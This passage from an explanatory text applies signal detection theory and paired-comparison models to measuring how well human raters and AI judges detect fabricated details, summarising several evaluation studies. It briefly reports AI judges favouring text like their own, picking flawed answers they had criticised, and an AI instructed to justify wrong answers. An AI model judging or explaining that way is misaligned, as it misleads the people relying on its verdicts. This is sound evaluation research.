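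| 2, probably supported | 9 | 11 |
| 1, surely supported | 20 | 60 |

A single session with one rater gives hit and false-alarm rates at three thresholds. If only a rating of 4 counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.14, almost the same as rater B's. Counting 3s as well gives 0.71 and 0.29. Counting everything except 1s gives 0.80 and 0.40, the same as rater A's.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A rater who can't tell the items apart produces a straight diagonal line, and a better rater produces a curve that bows towards the top left. The area under this curve equals the probability introduced in the previous section as the AUC.

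If both humps are normal with the same spread, the AUC follows from d′. The difference between one random draw from each hump averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the fabricated item is the more suspicious one with probability

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$ and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.095 the AUC is 0.78. Joining the three points in the example with straight lines gives only 0.75, because the lines cut across below the curve. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore recommend fitting a smooth curve.

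An AUC below 0.5, or a negative d′, means that the rater tends to find true claims more suspicious than fabricated ones. Bias alone can't cause this, since moving a threshold leaves the order of the items unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports such a reversal in an AI judge. When GPT-5.4-mini rated whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, its AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. A human rater with a negative d′ is probably misreading a cue, for example by taking a precise date as a sign of truth, although chance in a small sample or mixed-up response buttons could also produce the result.

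### Unequal spread

Fabrications may well vary more than true claims in how suspicious they look, since a set can range from absurd to almost perfectly convincing. Similarly, in memory experiments where people distinguish studied words or faces from new ones, the studied items typically vary more in how familiar they seem. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives about 0.80 as the typical ratio of the spread for new items to the spread for studied ones.

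Researchers can check whether the spreads are equal by plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ at each confidence level. If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope $s$ is the spread of the distribution for supported details divided by the spread for fabricated ones. Equal spreads give a slope of 1. A single pair of rates isn't enough to determine the slope, so researchers who collect only yes/no verdicts have to assume the spreads are equal.

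Getting this wrong can make a change in threshold look like a change in ability. Take a rater with a slope of 0.8 who starts from rater A's rates, for a calculated d′ of 1.10. If the same person becomes more cautious and lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.137, the hit rate falls to 0.57 and the calculated d′ rises to 1.26, as if caution had made them more perceptive. The AUC avoids the problem. With $b$ as the height of the line where $z(F)=0$,

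$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

This gives an AUC of 0.79 at either threshold. Multiplying $z(\text{AUC})$ by √2 gives $d_a = 1.15$, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread.

### How much a hundred judgments reveal

Suppose rater A's rates come from 50 fabricated and 50 supported items. Another 50 of each would have given somewhat different rates, and an approximate standard error for d′ is

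$$\text{SE}(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_f\,\phi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_s\,\phi(z(F))^2}}$$

Here $n_f$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of fabricated and supported items, and $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. Each term is the sampling variance of a rate, converted to the $z$ scale. For rater A the terms are 0.041 and 0.032, so the standard error is 0.27. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.57 to 1.62, so rater A could be anything from a weak detector to a decent one.

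The difference between two such raters has a larger standard error, about 0.38, so their measured sensitivities would have to differ by roughly 0.75 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Reducing one rater's standard error to 0.1 would take about 365 items of each kind. The criterion is easier to measure because its standard error is half as large. A hundred judgments from each rater are plenty to show that A and B use different thresholds, but they give little evidence about whether one is slightly better at detection.

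The balance between fabricated and accurate items affects the precision of d′ as much as the total number of items does. With only five fabricated items out of 100, the standard error of rater A's d′ rises to about 0.65. A study that matches real-world prevalence to get a realistic response threshold therefore needs a very large number of items, or has to pool many raters, to estimate d′ with useful precision.

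### An experiment with AI-literacy videos

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 897 Canadian adults to test whether learning about generative AI helps people recognise false news. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Another watched a video about using the same tools to make art, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events shown in eight news items, each a headline with a picture, had ever occurred. Four items were genuine and four were false and AI-generated.

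People who had watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group, a difference of about four percentage points when the rate is near 50%. The increase was similar for genuine and false items. Average d′ was 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 in the disinformation group, with no significant difference across the three groups. (The art group's average is printed as 0.52, but its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.38, so the figure must be a misprint for something near 0.2.) Across the whole sample, d′ was 0.15, equivalent to an AUC of 0.54. Measuring only how many false items people caught might have made the video seem to improve detection.

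The evidence for raised suspicion is weaker than the evidence that discrimination was poor. When Tulin and colleagues compared the criterion $c$ across groups, the disinformation group leaned further towards "fake" than controls did (−0.22 against −0.07), but the difference was not statistically significant. The significant result came from a regression on more than 7,000 individual answers. That result looks more certain than it is because the regression treated each answer as independent, although every person gave eight and people who doubt one story tend to doubt others.

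Eight items is also a very short test. With four of each kind, one person's d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.9, and hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1 are common. Tulin and colleagues changed these rates to 0.01 and 0.99, which gives a participant who judges every item correctly a d′ of 4.65. The log-linear correction would give the same person 2.56. Averaging over about 300 people per group cancels much of the random error, but not the effect of which correction is used. Warnings attached to AI answers raise the same question of whether they improve detection or only add suspicion.

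### Does the theory fit facts?

The theory describes noisy sensations, such as when the same weight feels heavier on one lift than on the next. A rater who knows that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2020 has no such sensation to judge and will reject "2023" every time.

The humps can also come from differences between claims, some of which happen to touch on things the rater knows, rather than from noise inside one person's head. In that case d′ describes a rater together with a set of items, so replacing crude fabrications with subtle ones would lower it even if the rater stayed the same. The criterion has a similar limitation. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from ordinary true/false labels depends on the mix of examples and can't be compared across tests. Cacioli, who applies the theory to language models, uses it to measure performance and makes no claim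 about what goes on inside them, and it can be used the same way for raters.

The all-or-nothing items cause more trouble. Suppose a rater either knows that a claim is false or guesses. If they know a share $k$ of the fabrications and flag everything else at a rate $g$, the hit rate is $k + (1-k)g$ and the false-alarm rate is $g$. Under this model, rater A knows 67% of the fabrications and rater B only 42%, but they are equally sensitive under signal detection theory. Both results come from the same hit and false-alarm rates, so whether A looks better than B depends on the choice of theory.

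The theories make different predictions about what happens when A becomes more cautious. If A's false-alarm rate falls to 0.137, signal detection theory predicts a hit rate of 0.50, and the know-or-guess model predicts 0.71. Confidence ratings can test the theories without a second experiment, because the know-or-guess model predicts a straight ROC line, while signal detection theory, with its overlapping normal distributions, predicts a curve. Wixted argues for the curve because people report degrees of confidence, such as 80% or 90%, rather than simply knowing or not knowing. That is reasonable for faces in a memory test, but a rater judging facts probably knows a few claims outright and has a graded sense of how plausible the rest are.

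Such a mixture distorts d′ more than the AUC. If a rater knows 30% of the fabrications for certain and can't distinguish the others from true claims, d′ is 0.46 with a false-alarm rate of 0.40 and 1.57 with a false-alarm rate of 0.02. The AUC is 0.65 regardless of the false-alarm rate, which is a good reason to collect confidence ratings and report the AUC. Wixted recommends that researchers who want to avoid the argument show raters two items and ask which one is the target, since the rater then has no threshold to set.

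## Measuring detection through paired comparisons

Suppose a rater reads two biographies of Glover Teixeira, one of which contains a wrong date, and is asked which is more accurate. The rater only has to judge which text seems more doubtful, not how doubtful a text must be to be flagged. Raters also choose between answers in preference training, so a paired test resembles that work more closely than a yes/no test does.

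### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) describes a way to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. People who compare the same two samples many times don't always choose the same one, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to build a scale. Two samples are far apart on the scale if one wins 95% of the time and close together if it wins 55% of the time.

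The theory assumes that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The distance between the typical impressions, $S_1$ and $S_2$, then follows from the choices:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the $z$-score corresponding to the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the impressions of the two samples, and $r$ is the correlation between those impressions within a single comparison. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions.

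If every pair had its own $r$, there would always be more unknowns than equations. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, gives every sample the same spread and treats the impressions as independent. With that spread as the unit of measurement, the law becomes

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\;x_{12}$$

Thurstone considered this suitable only for "rather coarse scaling". It makes the same assumptions as the equal-spread model behind d′, but here raters compare how suspicious the outputs seem rather than how excellent they are.

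### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo points

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number $\pi$, its worth, and sets the probability of choosing item 1 over item 2 at

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1+\pi_2}$$

Setting $r = \log \pi$ gives the reward-model formula from the first section, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928 for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to taste tests, where tasters find it easier to judge a few samples at a time.

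One of Bradley's examples compares four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Fitting the model to all the results gives versions 1 to 4 worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which predict that version 2 would beat version 1 83% of the time. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but the model can predict that version 3 would win 62% of those comparisons, because both were compared with versions 1 and 2. Researchers can rank many AI models in the same way without testing every pair.

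Combining several people's choices can hide disagreement. In another of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Their combined result, 8 out of 20, makes the diet look slightly below average, which was neither judge's opinion. Thurstone had warned about groups divided by prejudices for or against particular features. An average could mislead in a similar way if half the raters reward accuracy and half reward fluency.

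The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models use slightly different curves (logistic and normal), but Bradley reports that they give very similar results in practice. In Thurstone's Case V, an item that scores 1 unit above another wins 76% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 1.15.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess and from chatbot leaderboards, put such scores on a larger scale:

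$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_1-R_2)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so multiplying a Bradley–Terry difference by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 200 Elo points if raters choose on accuracy alone. On a chatbot leaderboard, a 200-point lead may come from tone, formatting or anything else users like.

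### Why choosing is easier than flagging

Suppose a rater with sensitivity d′ judges one answer at a time, and half the answers contain a fabrication. The rater's suspicion follows one distribution for fabricated answers and another for supported ones. If the rater is unbiased, the threshold for calling an answer fabricated lies d′/2 from the centre of each distribution, so the rater judges both kinds of answer correctly with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$.

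In a paired comparison, the same rater sees one fabricated and one supported answer together and picks the less suspicious one as more accurate. The rater is correct whenever the fabricated answer arouses more suspicion. The probability of a correct choice is the AUC from the previous section, $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\sqrt{2}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent levels of suspicion.

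| d′ | Correct when judging one answer | Correct when choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

The rater in the right-hand column is no more perceptive but has read two answers instead of one. For the same amount of reading, pairing gives about the same precision. At a d′ of 1, the standard error is about 0.26 when 100 answers are judged separately and about 0.27 when they are judged as 50 pairs.

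In a paired test, the share of correct choices estimates the area under the ROC curve (AUC) whatever the shape of the two distributions, so researchers don't have to fit a curve. Stanislaw and Todorov add that this requires raters not to favour either alternative in advance.

Comparing percentages across formats without this conversion would be misleading, since raters who score 76% on pairs may be no better than others who score 69% on single answers. The conversion isn't completely reliable either. Langley (2006) notes in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* that the √2 relation holds in experiments on detecting a signal but sometimes fails when people have to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and judging facts seems closer to the second task.

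Such failures may occur because a rater's impressions of the two answers aren't independent. A rater in a suspicious mood will doubt both answers more than usual, and this shared doubt cancels out in a comparison. If the impressions have a correlation of $r$, the probability of a correct choice is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2(1-r)})$. At a d′ of 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases this probability from 76% to 84%. A researcher who assumed independence would overestimate how well the same rater could judge answers separately.

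### Position bias

A rater comparing two answers may favour the first. According to Michael Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, people in two-choice experiments often favour one position.

Randomising the order prevents either answer from gaining an advantage, but position bias still lowers the number of correct choices. Suppose a rater picks the first answer in 88% of pairs where it is accurate and in 42% of pairs where the second is accurate. The rater is correct 88% of the time in one order and 58% in the other, an average of 73%. Converting that average directly gives a d′ of 0.87.

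University of Birmingham course notes on signal detection theory give a formula that allows for the bias by treating "the first one" as the response to count:

$$d' = \frac{z(H)-z(F)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$H$ is the share of "first" responses when the first answer is accurate, and $F$ is the share when the second is accurate. For this rater the result is 0.97, so the bias had reduced the rater's measured sensitivity by about a tenth. Bradley makes a similar point about statistical models of order effects, none of which implies that balancing the order fully corrects for those effects.

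### What to do with ties

Thurstone's law and the basic Bradley–Terry model both require raters to choose one of the two outputs. Raters who see no difference may want to call a tie, and the researcher then has to decide how to count it.

Bradley describes two extensions of the model that allow ties. In the first, from Rao and Kupper in 1967, the rater declares a tie whenever the difference between the two impressions falls below some threshold. Ties then remove the close comparisons, where the rater would have made the most mistakes, so ignoring ties overstates the rater's accuracy. In the second, from Davidson in 1970, ties remove the same proportion of correct and incorrect choices, so ignoring them does not bias the estimate of accuracy.

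Bradley considers the choice between these models a matter of intuitive appeal and says they give very similar results in applications. For estimating d′, however, the choice can matter a good deal. The threshold model seems more natural for fabricated details, because a rater who has noticed an error has little reason to call a tie. With suspicion normally distributed, it gives

$$d' = \frac{z(P_{\text{correct}})-z(P_{\text{wrong}})}{\sqrt{2}}$$

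where both probabilities are shares of all the pairs, including ties.

### A test with one to three planted errors

Findeis and colleagues tested human and AI judges on pairs of long factual answers. They took 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that require detailed factual answers, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice. They asked for five sentences on 80 of the prompts and eight on the other 20. A low randomness setting kept the two answers similar, though rarely identical.

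The researchers then changed one to three facts, such as names, dates or numbers, in one answer of each pair and tried to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. They call the labels only "likely" correct because an error they missed in the supposedly better answer could make a label wrong.

One prompt is a question about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. In the altered answer, the tower has nine storeys and began to lean because of an unstable foundation "and possibly sabotage". In the other answer, it has eight storeys and leans because of the soil. A reader who knows nothing about the tower can see that the storey counts differ, a clue that neither answer would provide alone. But the answers also differ in many harmless ways, so the reader still has to work out which differences matter.

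Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. On average, they called a tie 18% of the time, and when they chose, they agreed with the truth label 76.83% of the time. Their choices were therefore correct on about 63% of all pairs and wrong on about 19%.

| Treatment of ties | Share correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 76.8% | 1.04 |
| Count each as half correct | 72% | 0.82 |
| Treat them as close calls | 63%, with 19% wrong | 0.86 |

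The first figure is probably too high, for the reason given above, and the other two nearly agree. At a d′ of 0.86, the same people would get about 67% right if they judged the five-to-eight-sentence answers one at a time and half contained errors, which is clearly better than guessing.

A hundred pairs is a small sample. If all the choices had been independent, the 95% interval for the first d′ would run from about 0.8 to 1.3. The actual interval should be wider because the three annotators judged the same pairs.

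A bigger problem for interpreting the result is that Findeis and colleagues describe the annotators' verdicts as preferences but don't report the question they asked, either in the main text or in the dataset appendix. If the question was "which is better?", some annotators may have noticed an error and still preferred the answer that contained it. The paper also doesn't report whether annotators could search the web. If they could, the result partly reflects how much effort they were willing to make. The study gives a useful estimate of how often ordinary annotators side with the more accurate of two similar texts, but not of how well they can detect errors when they try.

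### AI judges on the same pairs

Findeis and colleagues gave the same pairs to several AI judges. GPT-4o, with a simple prompt to choose the better text, picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time. Adding a fact-checking tool raised this to 81%. The tool, based on SAFE, gives the judge a list of the facts it found true or false in each answer.

GPT-4o reached 78% without any search when given a more detailed prompt, which among other things has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two texts. Adding the fact-checking tool raised this only to 80%. Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure brought no notable improvement.

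The human score of 76.8% isn't directly comparable with the tool-using judges' 80% and 81%, because annotators could call a tie, while the judges had to pick one of the two texts in their final verdict. If ties are split evenly, the annotators score 72%, above the simplest AI judge and below the others. The AI judges also ran on a 2024 model, and judges using newer models would probably do better.

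The same study shows that AI judges can do worse than chance when the wrong answer has a more appealing style. On a set of difficult programming problems, judges without tools compared a correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. They chose the correct one only 26% to 42% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour text resembling their own. Running the code raised the GPT-3.5 judge's score from 31% to 71%.

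### When pairs beat single ratings

Paired comparisons are most useful when raters have no common scale. One rater's 4 out of 5 for accuracy may be another's 3, but both can still agree on which of two answers is more accurate. But a choice doesn't record how much more accurate the rater found the chosen answer. Bradley reports that if proper measurements were available and met the usual statistical assumptions, paired choices would be only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, as efficient as those measurements in large samples.

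Paired comparisons can't measure how often a model fabricates details. If two biographies each contain five false claims, the rater still chooses one, and the data look the same as if both had been nearly perfect. To estimate that rate, raters have to judge answers or claims individually.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using AI judges. The judge either saw both answers and chose between them, or scored each separately, in which case the higher-scoring answer won. The study used 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer followed the instructions and the other looked impressive but did not, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot answers.

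| AI judge | Adversarial: pairs | Adversarial: separate scores | Ordinary: pairs | Ordinary: separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 78% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 69% | 52% |

Direct comparison worked better on ordinary answers and worse on adversarial ones, which were designed to look good. On the adversarial pairs, the gap was 16 points for the weakest judge in the table but only 2 for GPT-4o, so stronger judges may be less vulnerable. Part of direct comparison's advantage on ordinary answers may come from the scoring method, because the judges' ratings there were used as they were to compare answers, and two answers often get the same score on a short rating scale.

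The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices on the adversarial pairs. In 64 cases, the judge had correctly described a weakness in the bad answer and then chosen that answer anyway, so a wrong choice doesn't prove that the judge missed the weakness. When the judges analysed each answer separately before comparing them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 68% to 78%, and GPT-4o's stayed at 86%.

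All of these results concern AI judges, and the adversarial answers failed to follow instructions rather than containing fabricated facts. Jeong and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people facing complex choices focused on a few easily compared features. A similar effect in human raters is therefore plausible, but testing it would require giving one group of raters the answers in pairs and another group the same answers one at a time.

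### A procedure for paired tests

1. Pair two separately written answers of similar length and style, and plant an error in one, so that a comparison doesn't lead straight to the error. Include some pairs with no planted error, to see how often raters claim to find a difference anyway.
2. Have raters read each answer separately and write down its most doubtful claim before they compare the two. This adapts the method that helped GPT-4o mini, and the notes show whether a rater who chose correctly had found the actual error.
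3. Ask "Which is more accurate?" as a separate question from "Which is better?". Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, argue that having evaluators rate separate criteria makes it harder for them to follow their gut and overlook something relevant. For the same reason, the accuracy question may change the answer to the other one. A study of ordinary preferences should ask "Which is better?" first, or put the two questions to different groups.
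4. Randomise which answer comes first, record the order, and calculate d′ from the two orders separately.
5. Let raters say that they can't tell, but then ask which answer they would choose if they had to. The forced choices give a d′ that doesn't depend on how ties are counted, and the first responses show how often raters had no clear preference.
6. Ask how confident the rater is in each choice. Two raters who both score 75% may differ greatly if one is certain about half the pairs and guesses the rest, while the other is mildly confident about all of them.
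7. Publish the exact question, the time allowed and the tools that raters could use. Without these details, a score such as 76.8% is hard to compare with any other.

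## Choosing raters, time limits and tools

The annotators who compared pairs of factual answers might have done better with a search engine or more time. An AI assistant might have helped or hindered them, depending on what it showed them. The most detailed evidence on these choices comes from the Google DeepMind study, in which raters with web access checked individual sentences from a chatbot's answers.

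### Crowd raters and an AI fact-checker

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, without planting any errors. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the correct label.

The raters being tested came from Prolific, a website for recruiting people to do paid online tasks. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a tutorial and a short quiz, the raters saw whole answers, each with one sentence to verify, and could search the web. The first wave had 475 participants. The analysis used at most 28 ratings from each person, which left about 5.5 per sentence.

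On average, a single rater agreed with the truth label 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict agreed 80.6% of the time. (The appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The team's AI fact-checker, a version of the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed 87.7% of the time. The team had trained it to split a sentence into claims, search for each one, select quotations and then give a verdict.

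### From accuracy to d′

The paper doesn't give the share of inaccurate sentences or separate hit and false-alarm rates, so d′ can only be calculated by making assumptions. If the raters favoured neither verdict, their accuracy equals $\Phi(d'/2)$ whatever the share of inaccurate sentences, which gives

$$d' = 2\,z(0.751) \approx 1.36$$

The same assumption gives the AI fact-checker a d′ of 2.32.

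The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a fifth of the sentences were inaccurate. Each row of this table then produces an accuracy of 75.1%:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 36% | 0.66 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.36 |
| 30% | 96% | 2.22 |

The raters could have been weak detectors who accepted most sentences or strong ones who flagged too many. A rater who accepted every sentence without reading it would have scored 80%. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show which they were, and any study of this kind should publish them.

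### Why the majority vote helped so little

If five raters are each right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them are right with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

For $p = 0.751$, the formula gives 89.8%. The actual vote reached 80.6%, or 84.7% if the appendix is correct, so raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. A few careless raters can't explain the shortfall, because if each sentence's raters are drawn at random from the pool, each rater's vote still has a 75.1% chance of being right and the formula still gives 89.8%.

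Uneven difficulty can explain this result. If each rater is right 88% of the time on 78 out of 100 sentences, but only 30% of the time on the other 22, single raters average 75.2% and a majority vote of five gets 80.5% right, almost exactly as in the study. The vote is right on nearly all the easy sentences but on only 16% of the hard ones, which is worse than a single rater's 30%. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because accuracy would fall toward 78% as the vote became nearly always right on the easy sentences and nearly always wrong on the hard ones.

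Most raters may contradict a sentence's truth label because the error is subtle, because everyone who looks up the claim finds the same misleading page, or because the label is wrong and the raters are right. The published totals don't distinguish these causes. A researcher with the individual votes can find the sentences where most raters contradicted the label and have those rechecked first.

### Giving people the doubtful sentences

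Jain and colleagues used their raters more effectively by relying on them only where the AI fact-checker had low confidence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted results, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining results that agreed on a verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

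The overall gain over the AI alone is only about 1.6 points because the 10.8-point improvement applies to those 280 sentences, which are 15% of the set. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the result may be slightly too high.

This arrangement works only if the AI's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. If it misjudged the subtlest fabrications with high confidence, nobody would check them.

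### Evidence helps, verdicts mislead

In the next experiments, ten separate groups of about 72 people judged the low-confidence sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table gives their accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences. The paper does not report the 45%, which follows from the group's other two figures and the AI's accuracy.

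| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this over-reliance on wrong verdicts, and a verdict with only a confidence score also misled raters. Every assisted group had seen warnings that the AI's output could be misleading, so such warnings weren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

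Two other formats helped little. Raw search results without selected quotations left accuracy at 68.7%, although raters who saw them spent the longest on each sentence. In a "debate" format, the AI argued for both verdicts side by side. This format didn't cause over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, perhaps because there was so much to read.

Showing raters the AI's verdicts might not be worthwhile even if the AI improved. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing reasoning and a verdict would give better results than showing quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI's own verdicts would be more accurate than those of the raters who saw them. The real rates would shift, since raters do better on easier sentences, but a verdict would still help most when the AI was reliable enough to do without the rater.

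Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Unassisted raters were 68.9% accurate on the 280 sentences with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus made raters slower and possibly more accurate on sentences the AI had got wrong, but those who saw reasoning and a verdict still relied too much on them.

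Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern in a different task. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, and 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the article, and faster. People with explanations were also fast but caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes refused and explained the mistake instead. The result therefore applies mainly to one-sided explanations. There were also early signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, so the full article may be the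 better aid for those.

Explanations could do harm if raters rely on them instead of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers an AI's verdicts on claims, with two source documents they could open. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, but used them less when they also had an explanation.

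The task instructions also affected what people checked. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get people to engage with it, the researchers instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. The original question is better for studying detection, because a rater can answer the new one by deciding whether the AI seems trustworthy.

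### What changed with practice

To get enough ratings for a vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with quotations and let anyone from the earlier experiments join. The majority vote's accuracy on the 280 hard sentences rose to 84.5%, compared with 71.3% for the unaided vote in the first wave. Combining the majority vote with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3%, the study's best result.

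That comparison mixes two changes, because the raters had evidence and many had also done the task before. A third wave, with about 470 people in each group, suggests that practice mattered more. Unaided raters agreed with the truth label 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, which would raise d′ from 1.36 to 1.88 if they favoured neither verdict. Their majority vote, combined with the AI, reached 90.3%. For raters who saw the AI's evidence, the figure was 90.5%, a negligible difference.

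Seeing the AI's verdicts clearly made practised raters less accurate on the hard sentences. They were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% with the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence.

The researchers attribute the improvement to experience with this task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks. Slower work may also have contributed, since raters got through about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and about 13 in the third, although three of the four groups in the third wave also had AI material to read. Some of the weaker raters may have stopped signing up. Whatever the cause, measurements of raters' ability go out of date, and so do tests of the tools they use. A study that lasts for months should repeat its unaided condition alongside each new condition.

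### Crowd workers, trained raters and specialists

The improvement agrees with earlier work on people checking public claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on thousands of judgments by crowd workers, reports that the workers' verdicts often matched experts' and that their work improved with experience.

Recruiting self-described experts is a less reliable way to find qualified raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with a background in the subject reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. Prolific's label for the expertise, "English language", may not have made clear that it meant linguistics. Although the task was not fact-checking,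 the same problem would affect a study that relied on a tick-box to find historians or nurses. A short qualifying test with known answers would be safer.

Specialists can do badly too. The PhD students who judged research reports in their own fields for *DeepFact* were right on 60.8% of the hidden test sentences. This doesn't show that they are worse raters than the Prolific workers, who scored 75.1%, because the reports were much harder and most of the hidden sentences contained a planted error. To compare types of rater, researchers have to give them the same items. Jain and colleagues' data can't provide that comparison because their trained raters supplied the truth labels, which left no independent key for scoring those raters.

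### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in the kind of text they handle every day. As Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe it, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors:

- a typing error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* identifies as one in the name of a medication
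- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug and overlooked diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians from 13 clinical sites missed an average of 66.6% of four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, so no single draft explains the result. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

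Only the first two errors resemble fabricated details. The other two are mistakes of judgment or omission, which require the physician to notice that something is missing. Physicians who felt uneasy about a draft but didn't correct it were also counted as missing the error.

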